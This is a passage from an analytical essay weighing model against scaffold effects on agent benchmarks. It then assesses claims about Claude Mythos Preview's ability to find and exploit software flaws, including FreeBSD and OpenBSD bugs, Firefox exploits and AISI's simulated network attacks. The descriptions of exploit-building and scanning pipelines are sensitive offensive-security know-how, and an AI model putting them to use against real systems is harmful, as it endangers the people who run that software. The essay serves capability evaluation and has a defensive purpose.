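The ReAct scaffold also had different tools. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. Starace's other two scaffolds shared one set of tools and multiplied Opus's odds of success by similar amounts, about 3.3 and 3.6. The tools may therefore explain much of the apparent benefit of planning.

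Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the harder questions, that prediction was wrong for Anthropic's models, of which Opus gained the most. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points.

Changing the scaffold made a larger difference on CORE-Bench than on GAIA. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from the paper's code and data. It is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), the source of the data that Gundlach and colleagues analysed. HAL's team reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in its standard scaffold and 78% in Claude Code. Anthropic's Carlini had brought the result to the team, which spent three days validating it. Correcting marking errors later raised the 78% to 95%, an increase unrelated to the scaffold.

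The older Opus 4.1 scored 51% in the standard scaffold and almost 10 points lower in Claude Code. The upgrade from Opus 4.1 to 4.5 looks like a loss of 9 points in the standard scaffold but a gain of about 36 in Claude Code. A comparison that fixes the scaffold can therefore show a clear gain or a clear loss, depending on which scaffold is used.

### The case that models matter more

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed public results for 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified. Bulut's model works on a scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

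log-odds of solving a task = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect − difficulty of the task

Across all 166 runs, the model accounts for 53% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the particular pairing of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If a company enters its new model only in its own new scaffold, which nobody else uses, no calculation can separate their effects on the score. The software still produces a split for such runs, but it comes mostly from statistical assumptions.

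Bulut therefore repeatedly removed runs whose model appeared in only one scaffold, or whose scaffold appeared with only one model, until every remaining model and scaffold had at least two partners. That left 35 runs, with ten models and ten scaffolds. In these runs, the model accounts for 81%, the scaffold for 14% and the pair for 5%. But the model's share could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 93%, and the scaffold's from 2% to 39%.

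Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives firmer numbers because far more of its models and scaffolds were tested in multiple combinations, and most runs try each task five times. From 143 runs, Bulut attributes 88% to the model, 8% to the scaffold and 4% to the particular pairing of the two, with an interval of only 82% to 93% for the model's share. Bulut also estimated each model's strength using only runs outside the benchmark's reference scaffold. Those estimates correlated at 0.95 with the models' scores in that scaffold, so models that were strong in other scaffolds were usually strong there too.

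None of these effects is strictly causal, because teams choose which model to put in which scaffold. A team with a good scaffold may also pay for the best model. The data also need cleaning, because two runs had result files that contradicted their published scores. Leaving those runs in would have inflated the pair's variance more than fivefold.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested eight models on 54 benchmarks themselves instead of relying on submissions. They ran each model in a general scaffold called Terminus-2 and in its developer's own scaffold (Codex for OpenAI's models, Claude Code for Anthropic's and Gemini CLI for Google's). After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found a gap of 0.451 between the best and worst models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a gap of 0.087 between the best and worst scaffolds. The gap between models was 5.2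 times as large.

The models ranged from GPT-5-nano, which is small and cheap, to Claude Opus 4.6, so a large range in results is unsurprising. The test also didn't pair every model with every scaffold. Claude Code ran only Anthropic's models, so its effect is hard to separate from how well it suits them.

METR found that neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly beat METR's own default scaffolds. This result is harder to dismiss because the test used strong models and heavily engineered scaffolds. Claude Code might have needed more tokens, so METR repeated the Opus 4.5 test with four times the token budget, and the preliminary estimate barely changed. METR tested Codex with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might suit it better, but doubted that switching models would have more than doubled the length of task the agent could complete.

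### Why the studies disagree

METR and the CORE-Bench team both tested Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code scaffold. METR found no clear benefit from the scaffold, while the CORE-Bench team found a gain of 36 points over CORE-Bench's standard scaffold. The two tests used different tasks and comparison scaffolds. A scaffold's effect is always relative to another scaffold, so the claim that Claude Code adds 36 points is incomplete unless it names the scaffold used for comparison.

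The choice of models matters just as much. Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example adds a much older model, which scores 10 in the old scaffold and 20 in the new one. The new scaffold still adds 10 points on average. But the model's share of the variation rises from 64% to 93%, and the scaffold's falls from 29% to 6%, only because the evaluator widened the range of models.

In real data too, the choice of models can change whether the model or the scaffold appears to matter more. When Wang and colleagues compared all five models on questions about long patient histories, changing the scaffold caused 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model. With only their three main models, the ratio was 1.45. Someone who wants to credit either the model or the scaffold can therefore choose a set of models that favors it and still report only correct numbers.

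| Study | Models | Scaffolds | Model / scaffold / interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, own experiment | Three, chosen for similar scores | Three, from bare to elaborate | 3% / 88% / 9%, with noise in the last figure |
| Wang and colleagues | Five open-weight models | Five released products | 58% / 12% / 12%, plus 18% noise |
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified where runs cross | Ten | Ten | 81% / 14% / 5% |
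| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 55, of widely varying ability | 45 | 88% / 8% / 4% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since Bulut measures log-odds and the others measure scores, but the pattern still makes sense. A forecaster looking at several years of progress should expect the model to account for most of it. A buyer choosing among this month's three best models may gain more from a better scaffold, especially if their current one is poor.

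Gundlach and colleagues got a result closer to that of Zhang and colleagues. In HAL's data, scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did, after controlling for the benchmark and the price of the run. But stronger models usually cost more, so comparing runs at the same price removes part of their advantage. The finding is therefore stronger evidence about value for money than about what caused a record score. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, which makes their effects hard to isolate.

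The split also depends on how much the scaffold does for the model, which in the extreme case has almost nothing left to decide. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a test of collecting trade data in which the scaffold handled retries, page-turning, duplicates and submission. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers gave those decisions back to the models and marked the answers against the true data, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Both changes were necessary, because the original marking gave invented records the same score as correct ones.

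Much of what a scaffold contributes can be mundane. On two kinds of medical task, Wang and colleagues found that scaffolds differed mainly in whether the agent delivered an answer at all. For the same model, the share of attempts that ended with an answer varied by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds. On questions that every scaffold answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. A developer who fixes a scaffold that often runs out of time can therefore report a large improvement in "medical reasoning" even though the reasoning hasn't changed.

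### How many scaffolds a test needs

Adding tasks to a benchmark, a common response to doubts about it, helps if the doubt is about the choice of tasks but not if it is about the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied how well HAL's rankings would survive a change of tasks and scaffolds, on a scale from 0 (all noise) to 1 (fully dependable). Across nine benchmarks, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems and 0.15 to 0.84 for the models alone.

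With an unlimited supply of similar tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models can rise only to

model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / number of scaffolds)

If the two variances are equal, one scaffold gives a ceiling of 0.5 and four scaffolds give 0.8. The scaffold's own effect doesn't appear in the formula, because a scaffold that helps every model equally leaves their order unchanged. Hardy and colleagues estimate that, with HAL's present scaffolds, even infinitely many tasks would add no more than about 0.10. HAL has only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, so these estimates are rough. Even so, an evaluator who wants to make a claim about models and has money for another thousand runs should probably spend it on another scaffold.

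Most questions about a commercial model could be answered by testing it in its developer's own scaffold, a rival's, and a plain loop that nobody has tuned to any model. If the new model wins in all three, it deserves most of the credit, but if it wins only in its developer's scaffold, the claim should name both the model and the scaffold.

### Whether model and scaffold are still separable

When Codex does something impressive, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, doesn't always know whether to credit the model or its harness, according to MindStudio's *Sam Altman Says the Harness Is Now Inseparable from the Model*. He no longer regards the two "as these entirely separable things". The remarks come from an interview that Stratechery published on 28 April 2026, in which the analyst Ben Thompson questioned Altman and Matt Garman of Amazon Web Services about a new service for running agents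 on OpenAI's models.

OpenAI sells both the model and the scaffold, so it benefits if people believe the remark. A customer who thinks the two belong together is less likely to rent the model and build their own scaffold, or to use a rival's model in Codex. But Altman also passed up an easy opportunity to credit the model. His claim can be tested. If model and scaffold were inseparable, the interaction between them should be large, and it should be hard to predict how they perform together from how each performs with other scaffolds or models.

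On average, the particular pairing of model and scaffold has only a small effect on scores. Bulut's analysis finds a pairing effect on both benchmarks, so the model's and scaffold's contributions aren't strictly separable. But the effect accounts for only 4% to 5% of the variation among runs where models and scaffolds overlap, and part of that is noise and unrecorded differences between versions. Bulut could predict a run's score from how its model and scaffold had done in other runs, with an average error of 4.1 points on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, the error was 7.4 points for pairs that had never run together, about the same as the 7.2-point error from averaging the same model's other runs.

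A scaffold can have a large effect that is still separable from the model's, though people sometimes mistake a large effect for an inseparable one. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% when HAL moved it from a specialised scaffold to a general one, and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. The gap between the models was 22 points with both scaffolds, so there is no interaction when the effects are measured in points. There is some interaction when they are measured in odds, because Sonnet's odds of success fell by a factor of about four and GPT-5's by about six. Whether the two effects are separable therefore depends partly on the scale, which a claimant can also choose.

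Small averages can hide exceptional pairings of model and scaffold. Bulut found that with one company's agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its best result, 53%, and GPT-4o had one of its worst, 26%, although GPT-4o reached 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. The CORE-Bench reversal is even larger. Altman was also talking about individual achievements, and he has a point there, because a variance share describes many runs over many tasks and can't divide the credit for a single program that an agent wrote.

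### When developers train a model inside its own scaffold

A developer can also make the model's and scaffold's contributions harder to separate by developing the two together. Gundlach and colleagues note that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts, while adjusting Claude Code to suit the model. Outside companies can't easily copy this because they would have to train their own model. Gundlach and colleagues don't claim to have shown that Anthropic benefits from this approach.

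Such training changes what swapping scaffolds measures. For example, a developer might train one version of a model in scaffold A and another in scaffold B, keeping everything else the same.

| | Runs in A | Runs in B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in A | 70 | 60 |
| Trained in B | 62 | 68 |

As a place to train and run this model, A is only 2 points better than B, because the model would have scored 68 in B if the developer had trained it there. If the developer releases only the first version, outsiders see it lose 10 points when they move it to B, and they may conclude that A is 10 points better. The other 8 points come from the fit between the model's training and its scaffold. Outsiders can't produce the second row, because only the developer could train that version.

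A buyer can still use the swap result, because moving this model to scaffold B will lower its score by 10 points. But the result no longer shows which scaffold is better designed. Testing every model in the same scaffold can also mislead, because a scaffold that looks neutral may put a model at a disadvantage if the model learned to work in a different one. Testing each model in its developer's scaffold removes that disadvantage, but it compares whole products again.

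There is some evidence that developers' own scaffolds suit their models. Shi and colleagues ran nine models once each on 82 difficult tasks, in Terminus-2 and in a second scaffold.

| Model | Second scaffold | Score there | Score in Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex (same developer) | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code (same developer) | 20.7% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI (same developer) | 13.4% | 11.0% |
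| GLM 5.2 | Claude Code (another developer's) | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Code (another developer's) | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | Claude Code (another developer's) | 3.7% | 6.1% |

The three models run in their own developers' scaffolds improved. Of the six run in Claude Code, which their developers didn't build, three got slightly worse, two stayed the same and one gained a little. Training models inside a scaffold would produce this pattern, but each task is worth 1.2 points, so Gemini's gain amounts to two tasks. Stronger models may also make better use of an elaborate scaffold, whoever built it. Running GPT-5.5 in Claude Code and Opus 4.8 in Codex would help distinguish these explanations.

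Other results count against a general rule, because some models and scaffolds evidently work well together without joint training. GPT-OSS-120B is an OpenAI model, but in Wang and colleagues' tests it did best in Anthropic's Claude Code on all four kinds of task. In OpenAI's Codex it completed none of the browser tasks. METR's preliminary figures suggest that Opus 4.5 works better in a simple loop and GPT-5 works better in a scaffold that compares several possible actions. METR built both scaffolds and tuned neither to a particular family of models.

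The CORE-Bench team offers two explanations for Opus 4.5's jump in Claude Code. Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to its own scaffold, or the standard scaffold's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hold back stronger ones. The first would give Anthropic an advantage that rivals can't easily copy, while the second would mean only that the standard scaffold was out of date. Testing a third scaffold, with no such instructions and no connection to Anthropic, could help distinguish the two explanations. If Opus 4.5 also scored near 78% there, tuning to Claude Code couldn't be the main reason for the jump.

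## Judging a cybersecurity claim: Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, so almost nobody else could test it in a different scaffold. Several security companies instead tested other models on the same flaws. Their results show how much of the work older or cheaper models can do, but not how much better Mythos Preview would have done under the same conditions.

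A model can also be a big improvement at one part of security work and a small one at another. Finding a flaw involves searching a codebase for places worth reading, recognising the flaw and rejecting false alarms. An attacker then has to build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Defenders sometimes build exploits too, to find out how serious a flaw is.

### What Anthropic claimed and disclosed

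*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) claimed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. The paper reported thousands of high- or critical-severity flaws. It credited general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and said Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained the model for this work.

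Anthropic released the model through a programme to secure widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google and Microsoft among the launch partners. The company commits up to $100 million in usage credits and sets the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic therefore had a commercial interest in crediting the model, and it did so.

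The scaffold was simple, and Anthropic had used it with earlier models. The scaffold ran Claude Code in an isolated container with the target program and its source code, using a prompt that amounted to asking it to find a security flaw. As in the invented bug hunt, Claude first rated the files, then separate agents examined the most promising ones and could run the program to test their guesses. A final agent judged whether each report was real and interesting.

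People chose the targets, wrote the scaffold and hired contractors to check reports before the software's maintainers received them. For some browser attacks, researchers also worked with the model to make a finished exploit more serious.

Carlini and colleagues disclose more than most announcements do. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. They also report that, after several thousand scans of Linux, the model couldn't remotely exploit any of the flaws it had found.

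Carlini and colleagues compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on exploits and on an internal crash test, but not on finding flaws in these hunts. The main omission is a baseline result for Opus 4.6 running the same scaffold on OpenBSD or on FreeBSD, another free operating system.

### Which model found the FreeBSD flaw

The best-known result involves a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's software for sharing files over a network. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview "fully autonomously identified and then exploited" it, taking complete control of a test machine.

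The official credit is less specific. FreeBSD's (2026) advisory of 26 March credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", with no model version. Anthropic's disclosure record, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, also credits only "Claude". It shows that the report reached FreeBSD on 19 March, when Carlini could have been using either Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview.

flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026) raised this doubt. Its updates report that Carlini wrote to confirm that he had used Mythos Preview, which had been available to Anthropic's staff since 24 February. The advisory came out before the model was announced, which is reason enough for it not to name the model. The claim that he used Mythos Preview therefore rests on the word of Anthropic and Carlini, its employee, but nothing contradicts them.

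Carlini's emails complicate the claim that Mythos Preview found and exploited the flaw "fully autonomously". According to flyingpenguin, he adapted a flaw-hunting scaffold from Linux to FreeBSD, and Mythos Preview found the flaw in it. He then gave the model a separate scaffold for building exploits. The published account describes one scaffold with an extra instruction, and no human involvement after the initial request. If flyingpenguin relays the emails correctly, a person started the second stage. Carlini also told FreeBSD that he had validated the flaw and written the report himself. The model still deserves credit for the finding and the exploit, but "autonomously within scaffolds that a person built and started" would be more accurate.

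The critic also calls the discovery "retrieval", because MIT had fixed its own version of the same code in 2007 and the fix was in Mythos Preview's training data. The model may have remembered the fix, which weakens Carlini and colleagues' argument that finding an unknown flaw proves the model didn't remember it. But other large models had presumably seen the same fix, and most did badly when the security company Semgrep gave them the whole file, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the discovery.

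### Recognising a flaw in code that someone has picked out

AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, responded within days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, describes giving eight small or cheap models only the faulty FreeBSD function and some background on where the function's data came from. All eight detected the flaw. One, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time, cost $0.11 per million tokens.

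The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only one model recovered the whole chain of reasoning, and another recovered part of it, even though the prompt hinted at the kind of arithmetic involved. A model that had done well on FreeBSD classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

Fort's test can show that recognising a simple flaw no longer requires an expensive model, but not that the cheaper models would have found the flaw on their own, because AISLE already knew which function to give them. Fort acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided scan. He argues that a good scaffold would narrow the search in the same way, which is a reasonable hypothesis that this experiment didn't test.

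### Searching files and codebases

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested five models on a harder version of the task in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Its researchers gave each model the whole file containing each flaw, without further hints, and ran each model eight times. They concluded that no model correctly found either flaw.

The detailed results are slightly more favorable to the models. On FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding in two of eight runs. Opus 4.6 named it in seven of eight, but always after another finding, so Semgrep counted it as secondary. In those runs, a reviewer who read past the first finding would have reached the right function. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 missed every time.

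Vidoc Security, another company with a security product, got much better results from two of the same models. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes how Vidoc used opencode, an open-source scaffold. The model first divided the file into chunks (42 in the FreeBSD case), then a separate agent examined each chunk and could consult other files. Vidoc ran each case three times.

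| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE, first test | The faulty function, with context | All 8 models | 1 model fully, 1 partly |
| Semgrep | The right file, whole | Main finding in 2 of 40 runs, mentioned in 8 more | Main finding in 1 of 40 runs, mentioned in 10 more |
| Vidoc | The right file, in chunks that the model chose | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs, all by Opus 4.6 |

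Together, Semgrep's and Vidoc's tests provide a small, unplanned comparison of two models in two setups. On the OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 found the flaw in none of eight runs in one setup and in all three runs in the other, while GPT-5.4 never made it the main finding in either. The prompts and marking also differed, so chunking may not explain the whole difference. Still, the scaffold appears to have had a large effect, but only for Opus 4.6.

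Chunking probably helps because it turns a search into a series of recognition tasks. An agent that has to report on a single function can't instead report something more obvious elsewhere in the file. Chunking is legitimate here, since the model planned the chunks itself. But Vidoc chose the file, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the other chunks produced.

Choosing which files to scan matters because scanning them all is expensive. Vidoc spent up to $30 per file, and the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files. At $30 each, a full scan would cost over $1 million. Anthropic's scaffold reduces the cost by asking the model to rank the files first, but none of these tests measured whether Mythos Preview ranks them better than an older model would.

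Both models Vidoc used found a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, in every run, but they reached only partial results on the video software FFmpeg and on wolfSSL, another cryptography library. Vidoc's data therefore don't fully support its claim that public models "can already achieve much the same results", especially because it never tried to reproduce Anthropic's FreeBSD exploit.

### AISLE's search of the whole kernel

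AISLE answered the objection about hand-picked code with a real search. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a scanner that sends every file to a cheap model, usually GPT-5.4-nano. The model writes a security briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and reviews its own findings several times. It can search the rest of the code for words but can't run anything.

Fort first tried the scanner on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw. Six models found it in 13 of 18 runs. He then scanned the whole kernel, about 7.5 million lines, in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review, and AISLE's staff examined the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants. Some were real bugs, and FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed some of these by the time Fort wrote. The experiments, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in total for model use.

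This is much better evidence for AISLE's view than the first test, because nobody told the model where to look for the new bugs. But Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 were real bugs. The coding assistants that helped with the final review may also have been much stronger than GPT-5.4-nano, and he doesn't report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way.

AISLE also answered with a count. In *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Fort counts three published advisories each for AISLE and Anthropic, after adding Anthropic's March advisory to its two from April. The other two Anthropic advisories also credit only "Claude", so they may not be Mythos Preview's work. More importantly, AISLE uses a range of models, which have included Anthropic's. A tie between the two companies' systems shows that AISLE is good at finding flaws, but not that the choice of model made no difference.

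### More flaws, and much more money

The organisations that received Mythos Preview started reporting far more flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted publicly recorded flaws of high or critical severity from 21 notable organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

Spending rose at the same time. $100 million in credits would pay for about 5,000 hunts that each cost as much as the OpenBSD one. Epoch AI considers the practical gain in discovery unclear because earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as many attempts. Anthropic could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the spending by giving Opus 4.6 the same budget on the same code.

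Anthropic has run something close to this test. Its researchers try each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects, and grade the worst crash it causes on a scale of 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. This comparison is the best evidence that the model itself improved the search. But a crash isn't always a security flaw, Mythos Preview may have used more tokens per run, and outsiders can't repeat the test.

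### One scan of curl

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. He expected a long list of problems from a Mythos scan, but the report he received in May listed five "confirmed" security flaws (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). His team judged that one was a real but low-severity flaw, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing".

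Earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, so the easy flaws were gone. Epoch AI suggests that those tools had found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. That may be right, but they had missed other flaws. According to AISLE, curl's next release fixed a record 18 security flaws. AISLE had found six of them, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had found one each.

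Curl's good security therefore can't fully explain why the scan found so little. The scaffold may be part of the reason. The report describes agents that read files and then rechecked their findings against the source code, whereas Anthropic's agents could also run the program and try to crash it. The comparison is also between one scan and several weeks of work by many teams.

A later result points the same way. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos "says it can't find any more" flaws in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Days later, AISLE had found six more, Fort reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. AISLE's system clearly did better than the Mythos scans on this codebase. We can't tell how much of the advantage came from its scaffold, its models or its staff, because AISLE hasn't published a comparison that separates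 them.

### Rejecting false alarms

Two days after AISLE's first post, a reader named Chase Brower pointed out that one of its models still reported a flaw after FreeBSD had repaired the function. Fort then tested the repaired code and published the results. The models raised a false alarm in 13 of 19 runs, and only one model was right every time.

False alarms at that rate would make a scanner useless. In a scan of 1,000 functions with one real flaw, it would raise about 680 false alarms along with the one correct report. The rate should be lower on ordinary code, which looks less like the faulty function than the repaired version does. Even so, the 8-out-of-8 result is much weaker evidence because most of the models also flagged the repaired version.

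A scaffold can remove some of these errors. The smallest model, GPT-OSS-20b, raised a false alarm in all three runs on the repaired function, but in none of three runs inside AISLE's scanner. The scanner's repeated reviews probably explain the difference. However, Fort counted only alarms about the known flaw, so his figures exclude any other false alarms in the same file.

In an independent test, *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two small models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first. A second run found it, but also produced many false positives.

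Anthropic can avoid much of this problem for memory errors, because its scaffold includes a memory checker. Carlini and colleagues report no false positives in FFmpeg and credit the checker. They also write that all 112 bugs found by the older Opus 4.6 and sent to Firefox's developers were real. If the previous model already had a perfect record with such a tool, Mythos Preview could not improve on it in such cases.

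The tool can't help with every flaw. A login page that lets in the wrong person may never crash, so someone has to judge whether the behaviour is a security problem. Mythos Preview's judgement may be better than older models', and both Stenberg and Epoch AI note that few of its reported bugs were false. But nobody has published how many of an older model's reports were false on the same code.

Mythos Preview was less reliable at judging how serious its findings were. In April, contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. Anthropic (2026) reports that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were actually high or critical. The April figure was therefore a poor guide to the larger batch, although the model didn't necessarily get worse, since the samples may have differed. The results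 for curl were similar. The model explained about twenty bugs well, but only one of the five security flaws it reported was confirmed.

Outsiders could check few of these findings for themselves. As of 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 97, according to figures from its public dashboard quoted by the security project Openwall (2026). Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, finds the low number of patches suspicious and objects to having to trust the company. He is right that outsiders largely have to trust it. But slow patching is weak evidence that the flaws aren't real, since maintainers had suddenly received hundreds of reports and Anthropic allows up to 135 days before it publishes the details.

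### Building a working exploit

Here Anthropic did publish a comparison between models. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a set of flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox and asked it to write working exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, whereas Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

The comparison has gaps. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many attempts Mythos Preview made, and the test left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that limits what an attack inside the browser can reach. The critic flyingpenguin adds that the success rate in Anthropic's system card falls to 4.4% without the top two bugs, so the 181 successes aren't 181 different attacks. But Opus 4.6 could have used the same two bugs and almost never succeeded. These gaps seem unlikely to explain the whole difference between 2 and 181 successes.

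The crash test gives the same impression. Mythos Preview achieved the highest of the five grades, full control of the program, on ten programs. Opus 4.6's best result was reaching the third grade once.

The FreeBSD exploit is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Carlini and colleagues admit that it was relatively simple because several of the usual defences didn't apply. According to flyingpenguin, the security company Calif.io used Opus 4.6 to build two working exploits for the same flaw in about four hours, three days after FreeBSD's advisory. Carlini and colleagues also mention this result, and note that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance. So Mythos Preview didn't make a previously impossible attack possible here, but it did replace an expert's help, which is a big change for anyone who has no expert.

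None of the three security companies properly tested whether models could exploit the flaws. Fort asked his models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible plans, but he didn't run any of them. He accepts that Mythos Preview may be unmatched at inventing such attacks. Vidoc didn't attempt an exploit, and Semgrep studied only whether models could find the flaws.

AISI did test attacks, and it has no model to sell. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, starting from inside the network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 under the same limit of 100 million tokens. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles.

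The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do against well-defended companies. The test also involved breaking into a network, which isn't the same as writing an exploit for a browser. But both models had the same budget, so AISI's result is decent evidence that the model itself had improved.

It was also an early version of the model. AISI's follow-up, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports that a newer checkpoint finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second attack, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the early Mythos Preview. People who argued about whether the two models were equally good were sometimes talking about different versions of Mythos Preview.

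Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. It estimates that the April version of Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The benchmarks come from several testers with their own scaffolds, which adds some uncertainty. Even the low end of the interval for Mythos Preview is a real advance, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as seven months.

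### What each company sells and what it concluded

| Company | What it sells | Its conclusion | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access to the model | The model is a leap in finding and exploiting flaws | Well for exploiting, less well for finding |
| AISLE | A system that can use many models | The system matters more than the model | Fairly well for finding, but AISLE didn't test working exploits |
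| Vidoc | Software for finding, checking and fixing flaws | Public models can find the flaws, so checking and ranking them is the hard part | Well for three of its five cases |
| Semgrep | Code-scanning software | Models do better when other software first picks out suspicious code | Partly, because Semgrep picked the function knowing the answer |

Each of the four companies reached the conclusion that suits its product. Anthropic and AISLE disagree about whether the model or the system matters more, so the four can't all be wrong. What the companies sell doesn't show which of them is right, but it helps explain which experiments they ran. AISLE and Vidoc chose recognition and search, where cheap models do well, while Anthropic published its most dramatic comparison on exploits, where its new model was furthest ahead.

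Even the companies' concessions tend to help them commercially. Anthropic says that Opus 4.6, which it sells, is still very good at finding flaws. AISLE published its models' false alarms, which also show why a customer might need AISLE's system to filter them. Vidoc's partial results on FFmpeg and wolfSSL are better evidence of candour, because they weaken its headline and don't obviously help to sell anything.

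Schneier has reportedly advised AISLE, so he isn't neutral either. Epoch AI and AISI have no security product to sell, and both found a clear gain in carrying out attacks. AISI's tests weren't designed to measure gains in discovering flaws, and Epoch AI looked for such a gain but couldn't separate it from the effect of the extra spending.

### A verdict on each part of the work

Mythos Preview probably made searching for flaws more productive, perhaps by a factor of about two if Anthropic's crash test is typical. But the large number of new flaws found in spring 2026 is poor evidence for a larger effect, because there was money for a huge number of attempts. AISLE also showed that a very cheap model can find real flaws across a whole kernel if the scaffold makes it read every file. An organisation that couldn't get Mythos Preview therefore had little reason to wait for it.

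Mythos Preview added little when the task was to recognise a simple flaw, such as FreeBSD's, in the right piece of code. Its contribution in subtler cases is less clear. Opus 4.6 recognised the OpenBSD flaw every time in Vidoc's scaffold, but neither of Vidoc's models fully worked out the flaws in FFmpeg or wolfSSL. Mythos Preview may well be better at these, and running it in Vidoc's scaffold would be a cheap way to find out.

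Most of the credit for rejecting false alarms should go to the memory checker, the repeated reviews and the people who read the reports. The model may have contributed more on flaws that don't cause a crash, but no published baseline exists to confirm this. People still needed to check its severity ratings.

Anthropic's attribution to the model holds up for exploit building. Mythos Preview far outperformed Opus 4.6 on the same Firefox flaws, and AISI found a smaller gain in a related skill with the budget held fixed. AISLE, Vidoc and Semgrep didn't try to build working exploits, so their results don't count for or against the claim. The size of the lead is uncertain, and Calif.io's result shows that an expert using the older model could match Mythos Preview on an easy target.

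## Judging a mathematics claim: direction, scale and earlier work

Much of the argument over Claude Mythos Preview was about whether its findings were real and how serious they were. Mathematics largely avoids those questions, because when a company publishes a proof written in Lean, anyone can rerun the check and get the same answer. People can then concentrate on who or what found the proof, how much it cost, and how much earlier mathematicians' work helped.

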